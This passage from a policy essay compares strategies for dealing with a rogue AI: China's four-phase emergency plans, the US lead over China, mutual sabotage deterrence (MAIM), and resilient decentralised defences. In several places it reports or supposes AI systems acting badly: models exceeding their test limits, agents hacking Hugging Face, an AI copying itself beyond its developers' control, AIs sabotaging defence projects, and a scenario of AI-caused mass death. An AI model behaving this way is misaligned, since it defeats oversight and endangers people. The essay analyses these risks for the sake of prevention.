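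Amodei has a commercial interest in his plan, since limits on distillation and on Chinese access to chips would protect Anthropic from competitors. But Anthropic's record supports his request for legislation. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. If even a company that worries about these risks will not promise to pause alone, its competitors probably won't either.

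### Emergency planning and China's four phases

A government can prepare for a rogue AI without leading in AI, much as it prepares for earthquakes it cannot prevent. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that US leaders could foresee many of the forces behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the consequences. They want the US government to plan for AI crises before one occurs.

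China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues suggest measures that would extend the same phases to catastrophes, including an AI that escapes its developers and copies itself.

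During prevention and preparedness, each company would decide in advance what to do if a model passed a threshold of dangerous ability. Companies would also share information about threats and set up direct channels to the authorities. During monitoring and early warning, they would test their models regularly and watch for suspicious user requests, while data centre owners would look for signs that a model was copying itself.

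The response and rescue phase begins once something has gone wrong. The developer would suspend staff and public access to the model and report to regulators. Data centres would cut off the hardware the model needed to spread. Recovery and reconstruction would then start with an investigation that did not seek to punish anyone, since the people closest to an accident are more likely to be honest if they do not fear blame. Companies and agencies would update and rehearse their plans.

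Chinese regulators had some practice in early 2026, when an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread through technology companies and local governments. Central authorities soon restricted it at state-owned companies and government agencies, and the national cyber response team warned that it could delete emails and important data by misunderstanding instructions. The authorities acted quickly, but the software did not resist removal and its users followed orders.

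A hostile system would be harder to handle, and the plan is weakest in the phase that would matter most against one. The thresholds and tests that Zhang and colleagues recommend mainly serve the first two phases, and they accept that the tests may miss unforeseen threats. Existing Chinese rules mostly address content and security harms rather than catastrophes. A survey that Zhang and colleagues cite found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. The Chinese government also cannot order a data centre in another country, such as Brazil, to cut off a copy of the system.

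Zhang and colleagues compare these plans with Western rules on reporting incidents. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Starting in January 2027, New York will require safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours. The EU's voluntary code allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These deadlines are too long for a system that could finish an operation in an hour. Still, emergency planning gives rivals little reason to feel threatened, and a country with no AI industry can do it too.

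### How a lead is supposed to make people safer

The other two versions of national action depend on the claim that a lead over China makes people safer. Fist and colleagues expect a longer lead to give the United States more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations. Amodei adds that well-built AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones.

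The leader in AI can stop to test a new model while its rivals catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the US lead at about seven months by date of public release, and perhaps two months more because US companies often hold back their best models. Amodei hopes that slowing down would gain "an extra year or two". If Chinese companies kept up their present speed, a one-year halt in the United States would turn a lead of seven to nine months into a deficit of three to five. Amodei's plan is milder than a halt, but the US lead leaves little room for delay.

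ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could keep up that speed, because much of their progress comes from following American ones. The top US companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation closes about half of that gap. Chinese companies also save money by copying proven methods and buying training data after its price has fallen. With less American progress to follow, they would slow down too, so ChinaTalk expects limits on US computing power or automated research to shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. *America First* also examines whether the United States could slow down without an agreement with China.

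The estimates are rough, and an average lead can be misleading. Chinese models are closest to American ones in agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software with little supervision. A rogue AI would use the same skill to hack other computers or improve itself. The time a lead provides is also useful only if the leader uses it for safety. A government that wants a lead but refuses to slow down, as Trump's does, gets little of this benefit.

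Defensive tools could plausibly work against a weaker attacker, because a country with better AI could find and repair flaws in its software before the attacker used them. But the most capable AI is also the one most likely to outwit its overseers, and it would probably be running inside the leading country. Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, have disclosed incidents in which models went beyond the limits of their tests. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. The leading country could therefore safely use the best defensive tools only after the alignment work that the extra months are meant to allow.

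Bargaining power comes mainly from chips. Anthropic describes compute as the most important ingredient of leading models and says that democracies have a substantial advantage in it. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up. But export controls protect the lead only while they stay in place, and they give Washington leverage in a negotiation only if it might relax them. Amodei wants to keep the controls while seeking cooperation with China, so it is unclear what the United States would offer. Beijing's hostile response to his essay suggests that the controls also strain diplomacy. Contact continued despite them. In the week of the chip rule, Trump and Xi agreed that people should be involved in military decisions that use AI, but that understanding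 did not limit what either country could build.

### Whether seeking a lead leaves less time

Critics object that a contest for the lead leaves every side less time for safety work. Chinese companies can follow each American advance, and their own advances then give Americans a reason to hurry. Amodei concedes that, among companies, "being ahead also accelerates the field". A focus on the rival can also distract from dangers at home. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how early concern about the misuse of AI in general narrowed to concern about China.

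The length of the US lead over China is a poor measure of how much time there is for safety work. If the United States stops just before it can build superintelligence and waits until China is about to build it, the time for safety work ends when China reaches that point. In the table, the seven-month lead is ChinaTalk's figure and the other numbers are invented.

| Policy | US could build it in | China could build it in | US lead |
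|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 24 months | 31 months | 7 months |
| US speeds up, and China partly follows | 16 months | 26 months | 10 months |
| US slows down, and export controls delay China | 30 months | 36 months | 6 months |

Speeding up gives the United States a longer lead but leaves five months less for safety work, and slowing down does the reverse. Delaying the rival adds time, which is a reason to prefer Amodei's combination of controls and restraint to the administration's controls and speed. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi similarly supports the export controls in an earlier essay by Amodei but objects to its commitment to racing. The controls could still fail if they pushed China to build its own chip industry sooner, and Bessent's account of the weak H200 orders is a small sign that this may be happening.

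Those who want to preserve the American lead reply that China is developing advanced AI for its own reasons, so American restraint alone would not end the contest. They can also argue that time spent studying models is more useful when the models are more capable. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about deception or hacking from the weak models of the time. Ten months with a nearly dangerous model could be more useful than fifteen with a weak one. But this supports building such a model first only if the leader then stops to study it. The White House accord does not commit any company to stop, and Amodei's speed limits are still an outline for a law.

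## The case for deterrence between rival states

A country that is falling behind in AI can try to catch up, or it can sabotage the leader. Supporters of deterrence think the fear of sabotage could restrain every government without a treaty, as long as each believed that its rivals would wreck any project they found threatening.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. The name imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after a first strike.

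The argument starts with the country that is behind. Suppose an American project has thousands of AI systems design their successors without human researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an intelligence recursion and expect it to produce superintelligence. If the Americans lose control of the result, China is in danger along with everyone else. If they keep control, they may soon have weapons that cancel out China's nuclear deterrent. China has a reason to stop the project in either case, and the United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese one.

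Hendrycks and colleagues believe the two countries are already in this position, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. They consider a voluntary halt unrealistic because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it. They also expect China to act against any American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence before it could succeed.

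### From spying to open attack

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks in five steps. The last column adds the main risk of each.

| Step | What a state does to its rival | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out what developers are building and how far they have got | Misreading the evidence |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly spoils training runs or makes chips fail more often | The rival sees an ordinary fault and carries on |
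| Open cyberattack | Disables a data centre or its power supply | Retaliation in kind |
| Physical attack | Strikes data centres or power stations | Deaths, and possibly war |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI | General war between nuclear powers |

They think cyberattacks would probably make physical attacks unnecessary. The gradual steps give the rival several chances to back down, provided both sides know the sequence beforehand and don't mistake a small attack for the start of a war. Governments would also build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly kept both superpowers vulnerable by limiting missile defences.

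Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. They hope governments will use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections and later install off-switches that several states control together. Eventually the rivals might develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision, and share the benefits.

### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

Threats of sabotage would have little effect on terrorists, who are less predictable than governments, so the strategy also includes nonproliferation. Governments would track AI chips through licences and inspections, protect the files of dangerous models from theft, and require safeguards in models the public uses. Hendrycks and colleagues want security good enough to stop a well-funded terrorist group but not the best foreign intelligence services. Keeping those services out could take years and drive away foreign researchers.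 It would also make it harder for rivals to check on each other. But an AI adversary would be a far better hacker than a terrorist group, so this level of security would probably not stop it.

Under the third policy, competitiveness, states would compete for strength without seeking a monopoly. They would build chip factories outside Taiwan, secure their supply of drones and use AI in military command, but people would still have to approve the most serious attacks. This is hard to combine with deterrence, because a country that gains chips and better weapons gives its rival more to fear. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short public version of the proposal, describes MAIM as a framework "designed to maintain strategic advantage". A Chinese official who read that might reasonably doubt that the United States meant to accept the same limits.

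### Whether either side could see the danger and name it

Deterrence of this kind depends on five conditions. Rivals must know what is forbidden and be able to detect it. The threat of attack must be credible, the attack must work, and a government that refrains from the forbidden act must be better off for doing so. Nuclear deterrence met most of these conditions fairly well.

During the Cold War, satellites could count missile silos, and nobody could miss a nuclear explosion. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design a new model. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis adds that even developers cannot predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and that they can improve a model considerably after its main training. Abecassis works on the governance team of the Machine Intelligence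 Research Institute and co-wrote its draft treaty, but the essay gives only his own views. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposers admit.

Outsiders had limited information in 2026, when US companies often held back their best models and the White House accord did not require incident reports. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that security at most AI companies is so lax that a capable state can steal what it wants. That may well be true, but a foreign government that stole documents would learn no more from them than the developers knew.

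Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to produce them. Abecassis points out that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish an act it cannot see without inspections. To get inspections, it would have to threaten something else, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI.

The line is also unclear. The proposers' main example is a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. Developers could approach that point gradually, with AI doing a little more of the work each month, and no single month would obviously justify an attack. By late 2026 Amodei was worried enough about this process to propose limiting its speed by law. Abecassis thinks a line at full automation also leaves very little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months or years between automated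 research and superintelligence, and that inspections would let states set earlier limits.

They also argue that a red line can deter even if it is vague. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. But automated research in a private data centre could continue for months unnoticed, whereas everyone would notice if the US power grid went down.

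Hendrycks and Khoja say that early, limited sabotage can itself serve as a warning to a rival that it has gone too far, and that deterrence does not depend on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a developer whose training run fails for no apparent reason has received no warning and may simply start it again. To work as a warning, sabotage would have to be open enough to identify the saboteur, who would then risk retaliation.

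### Whether the attack would work

The threat is most credible at the lower steps. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence services already spy on foreign technology companies and prepare cyberattacks as part of their ordinary work. A threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres is less credible. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr criticised the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), written for RAND, a US research institute. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates their view that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

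Better computer security could make this problem worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is broadly favourable to deterrence, warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. Companies have good reasons to improve their security after the events of July 2026, and if they succeed, they will remove the options short of missile strikes that a government might be willing to use.

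Abecassis doubts that sabotage would stop a determined state. Developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the damage. Computing hardware is varied and spread over many sites, and operators who notice an attack early can cut the electricity to protect the undamaged machines. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have hit. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides, but he had not seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped AI development.

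A delay can still matter when the lead is short. ChinaTalk put the American lead at about seven months, so an attack that delayed the United States by eight months would erase it if China kept working undisturbed. China probably could not count on that. If each side delayed the other by eight months, the lead would stay the same and superintelligence would arrive eight months later. That would help anyone who wants more time for safety work, but it would not satisfy Abecassis, who wants to prevent anyone from developing the technology for now.

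He would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Such a line is easier to see and enforce, but it would delay some of the benefits of AI. It is close to the limits on computing power in the draft treaty he wrote with Scher and colleagues. The proposers of deterrence are closer to this position than the dispute suggests, since Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to lead towards verified agreements and think voluntary halts would be worthless without some means of enforcement.

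### Whether holding back would pay

A superpower that refrained from nuclear attack kept its cities and its arsenal, but a government that gave up a superintelligence project would lose roughly what it would lose to successful sabotage. Rehman and colleagues conclude that even a credible threat might not deter. If sabotage worked 80% of the time, for example, a government that carried on would have a 20% chance of getting superintelligence, while one that stopped would have none. The threat would change the government's decision only if the attack also did it some other harm, or if stopping brought some reward.

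Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. If rivals reserved their worst attacks for the riskiest methods, the state might choose safer methods. It would also have to divert money from research to protection. This is a reasonable defence of deterrence as a way to slow a state down, but it is a weaker claim than the original one, that no state would dare to seek dominance.

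Guest (2026) suggests that the United States could lower the risk of attack by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. Such a promise is hard to make credible, because a country with an overwhelming advantage could break it with little fear of punishment. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, mentions that American developers could partly remedy this by writing rules that forbid their models from helping to overthrow foreign governments, but he thinks the United States may be unwilling to limit itself that far. In November 2026, the United States was offering China few such assurances and had just tightened its chip controls.

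### The wrong nuclear comparison

Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. In his account, peace rested on each side's secure ability to strike back, which made a first strike pointless, whereas under MAIM each side would be constantly ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from Cold War deterrence. They describe it as preemption, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and say critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of retaliation.

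If so, the record of attacks on young nuclear programmes is a better precedent than MAD, and that record is mixed. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's programme but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges without ending Iran's programme. Both targets were also much weaker than the United States, and neither had nuclear weapons at the time. In a contest over AI, the country under attack could have hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons.

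Rehman and colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other so anxiously that it attacks by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates this danger and that, without agreed steps, governments would attack with less warning. A frightened government might indeed attack even without MAIM, but one that adopts MAIM as policy will also prepare plans, train people and keep attacks ready, which would make it easier to act on a false alarm.

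The critics and proposers disagree about how quickly the danger would come. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that neither country would face a moment when it had to strike or submit. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that MAIM would operate like MAD, partly because a rival could steal models and stay competitive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. If they are right, the temptation to attack will be strong even if the doctrine is as impractical as the critics think.

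Delaney has put numbers on the argument, though they are one researcher's judgments. He estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States developed superintelligence alone. If China did expect that, he gives a 60% chance that it would launch attacks that delayed the Americans by at least six months. If it launched them, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down, which leaves a 40% chance that it would not. Together, these estimates imply a 42% chance of serious attacks, made up of about a 25% chance that the United States then backs down and a 17% chance that it refuses. If it refused, it might move its work to protected sites or go to war.

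RAND researchers have proposed a calmer alternative. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that each protect itself by dispersing and hardening its data centres and preparing society for disruption. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise relies on a more resilient AI industry to deter conflict. Both plans contradict the advice to leave data centres exposed.

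### What deterrence could do after an escape

A threat of sabotage works by influencing the people who decide whether to start or continue a project. If a system has copied itself beyond their control, they have no decision left to make. Threatening the system itself would achieve little, since it could lose one data centre and keep running in a hundred others. Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept this limit, relying on deterrence to prevent a runaway intelligence recursion and on nonproliferation to address the release of dangerous AI agents. They warn that after the release of even one powerful system, "there may be no wrestling back control".

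Deterrence would not prevent every escape. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test, even though no government had chosen to bid for dominance. Fear of sabotage might persuade a government to forbid the most dangerous kinds of research, but it can't prevent an accident in work that everyone considered acceptable.

Threats could become useful again if a government sheltered the escaped system. A state that gave it chips and electricity in return for new technology would still have an army, an economy and a power grid that other states could threaten. Those states could also use cyberweapons to shut down copies of the system in a country that could not or would not do so itself. This would be a form of containment, and the attackers would face the same difficulty as in Abecassis's exercises, where sabotage slowed AI development without stopping it.

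### Whether years of sabotage would make joint action easier

Some preparations for MAIM would help in such an emergency. Governments would already know where most of the chips were and who operated them, and would have practised disabling data centres. If they had reached the later stages of the proposal, they would also have inspectors on site, joint off-switches and agreed ways of contacting each other. A coalition that started without these would need to set them up while the system was spreading.

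The secret preparations could cancel out the benefits of the open ones. Under MAIM, rivals have promised to attack in response to certain events, including a dangerous loss of control, so a government whose company had lost control of a system would have a motive to hide it during the hours when other countries most needed to know. Years of covert sabotage would also give officials reason to mistake a rogue AI's actions for a rival's.

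The defenders' own tools might be unreliable too. Delaney notes that China could plant hidden code in American models, or merely claim to have done so, and that the United States might then not trust them for sensitive work, even though they might be among the best defences available in an emergency. An escaped system could also find and use the software flaws that spies keep secret. The WannaCry worm of 2017 spread using a hacking tool that Microsoft traced to a theft from the US National Security Agency. It reached computers in about 150 countries even though, unlike an AI adversary, it could not learn or change its plans.

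RAND's alternative avoids some of these problems. Dispersed, hidden and well-protected data centres would be harder for a foreign government to attack, but they would also be harder for outsiders to shut down if a rogue AI were running in them and their owners had lost control.

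## The case for many separate defences

Supporters of many separate defences want a society that could survive even if a treaty collapsed, a national lead disappeared, or a threat of sabotage failed to deter. Cities, hospitals, companies and governments would run different networks, keep their own backups and manual controls, and answer to different authorities, so an attacker that defeated one would still have to defeat the rest.

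Suppose 1,000 towns each have a 5% chance of losing their water supply in an attack. If their equipment differs enough to make the failures independent, about 50 towns will lose their water, and the chance that more than 100 do is negligible. Now suppose that all 1,000 use the same controller and that an attacker has a 5% chance of finding a flaw that disables it. The expected number of failures is still 50, but there is a 5% chance that all the towns lose their water together. Neighbours who could send enough water tankers for 50 towns could not supply all 1,000.

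An AI adversary would reduce this advantage. Human hackers have to choose their targets, whereas a system with thousands of copies could assign one to each town and look for a different flaw in each. Variety would make the attack take more time and compute, but it might not stop it.

The main proposals for separate defences are designed for different opponents. RAND's strategy is mostly about rival states, Narayanan and Kapoor worry about people who misuse AI, and the programmer Vitalik Buterin considers a hostile superintelligence.

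### RAND's plan to ride out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller think an all-out race is dangerous because each country expects the first one to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most important tasks) to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their AGI Rideout strategy gives priority to making the US AI industry harder to disrupt and to developing ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. The United States would then still have choices if AGI came late or someone else developed it first.

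An anonymous and unverified blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), lists the measures for riding out the transition as hardening, duplicating and dispersing facilities, protecting key staff, and creating two agencies, one to watch rivals' AI and one to speed up the response. The reviewer objects that if AI could rapidly improve itself, these measures might only postpone defeat. A country with working data centres could still lose to a far more capable state or AI system. The measures therefore protect better against a gradual change than a sudden one.

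### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the broadest version of the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing but doubt that it will outmatch people, because people can use AI too. In their view, what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and people can decide how much of it to give a capable system.

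They expect organisations to be careful about this, for example by trying a new system on minor tasks first and shutting down a robot that stole paperclips when asked to fetch them quickly. The Hugging Face hack partly contradicts this, since it happened during a test. The test did reveal the fault, but testing a system on minor tasks protects outsiders only if the system can't reach them from the test.

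Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences at the points an attack would target. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can catch suspicious patterns. Suppliers can also screen orders for materials that someone could use to make a biological weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the same protections would work against an AI that acted against its users' wishes.

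Opponents of nonproliferation argue that it would leave many products dependent on a few models, so one flaw could affect all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also argue that it would fail completely if someone stole a model or found a cheaper way to train one.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, argues that restrictions gain a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. It says governments should use that time to build defences. As a precedent, it cites programs that automatically search software for flaws. For years, these programs have worked on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. They helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had better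 access to their own systems.

The precedent is encouraging for large software companies, but an AI adversary would choose targets and break into them, which those programs did not do. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline in the early days of the internet. They add that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended today. A small agency may have nobody to repair the flaws that a free tool finds.

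*AI as Normal Technology* concedes that defence against a superintelligence would require humanity to unite and put AI under central control. Some measures it favours, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control, so it recommends pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. Early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers would help whether or not AI becomes superintelligent. The essay is therefore a good argument for resilience in general, but it doesn't claim that resilience alone would defeat an AI adversary.

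### A city water system during a month of attacks

An imaginary city of 200,000 people uses 60 million litres of water a day. Pumps lift water from a river to a treatment plant, which filters it and adds chlorine. More pumps raise the clean water into tanks, and gravity carries it to homes. Computers start the pumps, set the chlorine dose and report the level in each tank. For a month, a hostile AI is active on every public network and the electricity supply is unreliable.

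| Part of the system | Separate | Duplicate | Run by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps and valves | Keep the controls off the internet and the office network | Spare pumps, and controllers from a second manufacturer | Staff use switches and gauges at each station |
| Chlorine | Fit a dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose | A month's supply on site | Staff test samples with portable kits |
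| Electricity | Use generators that need no network signal | Spare generators and fuel | Staff start and maintain the generators |
| Orders and messages | Use radios that don't rely on the public network | Printed plans and contact lists | Staff confirm unusual orders in person |

Managers would still want to see the tank levels from their offices. A data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, would send those readings out without letting commands in. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends such links for sites that run AI models and says engineers can build these sites with proven technology.

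Isolation would not be enough, because engineers bring in laptops and software updates. Stuxnet probably reached Iran's isolated centrifuges on a portable drive. The small dosing pump would still limit the dose, because no software can make it deliver more than it can hold. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend similar methods from safety engineering and computer security, including fail-safes, duplicate parts and "least privilege", giving each user or program only the access its task requires.

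The supplies are affordable but bulky. If treatment and pumping take half a kilowatt-hour per 1,000 litres, the city needs 30,000 kilowatt-hours a day. Diesel generators would burn roughly 8,000 litres of fuel a day to produce that, or 240,000 litres in 30 days, about eight road tankers. At two milligrams of chlorine per litre, the plant would use 3.6 tonnes in the month. Keeping one person at each of ten stations day and night would take 42 people working 40 hours a week. A utility that automated its stations years ago may no longer employ that many people who can run them.

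The city could separate its controls, train staff and store chlorine without asking anyone. Fuel is harder because few utilities could store a month's supply. Most would need deliveries from a company that was also under attack, and hospitals and neighbouring towns would want the same tankers. Somebody with authority over the whole region would have to decide who got them.

Much of this would also help in a flood or an ordinary power cut, which makes it easier to justify to people who think an AI adversary unlikely. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players in a crisis exercise at RAND put stronger infrastructure among their three priorities. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also makes resilience a core part of national AI strategy.

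### Buterin's plan to speed up defence

Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to protect people from a much stronger opponent. He argues in *d/acc* for accelerating technologies that help defenders more than attackers and do not require a central authority. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He believes that where attack is easy, the likely result is either catastrophe or permanent rule by someone who offers protection.

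Buterin applied this idea to a well-known scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In the scenario's worse ending, an AI secretly infects most of humanity with biological weapons and kills nearly everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the AI extraordinary technology while everyone else's defences barely improve.

He estimates that cleaner indoor air could reduce the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate detection and quarantine by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction, and he suggests a range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold reduction would bring that to one or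 fewer, but a tenfold reduction would leave it above one, so measles would keep spreading. The factors are rough guesses and depend on most buildings and people having the equipment. An engineered disease might also be worse than measles.

Buterin expects defenders to win in computer security eventually, because developers could use AI to find the flaws in a program before releasing it. His evidence is weak, since it includes a trend in error rates from an AI-generated survey. He accepts that an attacker with sole access to the best search tool would find many flaws. Against manipulation, he wants people to have AI on their own devices that acts in their interest and checks what they read, and politicians, officials and programmers could get it first.

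He names three conditions for this to work. The AI must not control the local authorities responsible for physical security, it must not be able to hack all their defences at once, and it must not have persuaded people that defence is unnecessary. He does not promise that the defenders would win outright, but he hopes that a high chance of even partial failure would discourage a powerful AI from attacking. That is plausible if the AI already has a comfortable position to lose, but less so if it expects people to shut it down anyway.

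### Whether one gap is enough

Critics object that defenders must protect everything, while a stronger attacker needs to find only one gap. Food, water, chemical plants, nuclear weapons and self-driving cars all need protection, and an attacker could turn many of them into weapons. An AI that killed 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, might frighten the rest into submission. The AI might also use a scientific discovery that nobody had prepared for.

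An attacker may need only one gap in the defences to poison a city, but it would need many more to control a country whose other cities still function. Separate defences are therefore better at preventing total defeat than at preventing mass death, though a government might still surrender if threatened with mass death.

People are often the weak point in a defence, so one answer is to require several of them to approve any dangerous action. If an adversary has a 10% chance of deceiving each of three employees, and their judgments are independent, it deceives all three only 0.1% of the time. The rule helps much less against an adversary that can make many attempts at once. If it tries at 1,000 sites, the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 63%. The employees' judgments may also not be independent, because a convincing forged order from the director might deceive all three together.

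Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, asks who would build the advanced defences and when. In his scenario, the leading company wrongly trusts its AI, so nobody has a loyal superintelligence. By the time someone could build one, the hostile AI would be working to undermine the project. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction by AI, also doubts that defence will keep up. In the same discussion, he asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before it became a problem.

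Another participant, Abram Demski, adds that if all the best AI systems were allied, they could decline to develop a defence that threatened their plans, or develop a poor version. He doubts that having hundreds of AI companies would prevent this, because they would train their systems with similar methods and data. The defenders' own AI systems would then have the same problem as the 1,000 towns with the same controller.

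Tom Davidson defends part of Buterin's case. He suggests that a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for a separate list. If the AI left out an excellent idea, that would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo replies that employees would probably not agree on what the omission meant, and Davidson concedes that a company is unlikely to go to this much effort. Kokotajlo also fears that a friendly AI six months behind a hostile one would lose, whereas Davidson thinks six months matters little because both a takeover and building physical defences would take years.

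These objections apply most strongly to defences that need a trustworthy superhuman AI. People can install air filters, manual pump controls and small dosing pumps now, without asking an AI to design them. Kokotajlo agrees that there would be more time for such work if superhuman AI arrived later. However, he thinks protective measures are sometimes impractical. For example, societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, since they can't give everyone body armour. He also considers it essential that the most powerful AI systems be trustworthy.

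### Shared standards, disclosure and an off-switch

Separate buyers often choose the same product. If 1,000 towns each look for the cheapest reliable controller, many will buy the same one, and no town has much reason to pay extra for variety that mainly protects others. A regulator would have to track what the towns bought and perhaps limit how many could rely on the same controller.

Towns would also have to share what they learned. A town that finds a flaw in its controller should warn the manufacturer, which can prepare a repair before attackers learn of the flaw. If each town kept such discoveries to itself, an adversary could use the same flaw against one town after another. The US policy group ARI (2026) recommends formal information sharing for the AI industry and closer coordination between companies and government.

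IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes a common standard for AI data centres that would start with current best practice and rise to protection against the most capable states. A badly written standard could make every site vulnerable in the same way. A safer rule for water utilities would require each one to be able to run for 30 days without outside networks, but let it choose its own equipment.

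Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience requires many more institutions to act than nonproliferation does. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to work together, and someone has to send warnings to schools and hospitals. They think this is partly why governments are tempted to restrict a few AI companies instead.

Buterin would encourage owners to protect their own equipment by making them liable if an AI took it over and used it to cause a catastrophe. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a new authorisation each week. Each signature would apply to every chip, so the three bodies could not keep a favoured project running while stopping the rest. Even this strongly decentralised plan includes a worldwide off-switch,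 which carries the risks of concentrated power.

Buterin also supports a treaty on the most advanced hardware, which would bring him close to Scher and colleagues on chips. He expects armed forces to push hard for an exemption and insists that governments refuse it, because he considers military projects the main source of danger.

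## Whether one state could stop a rogue AI that has spread

Buterin's off-switch would work only if manufacturers had built it into chips before the emergency. Without it, a government would have to use whatever tools it already had. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a physical scientist at RAND, examines three options that the United States might be able to use alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect: nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the Internet, and AI tools that compete with the rogue AI or remove it.

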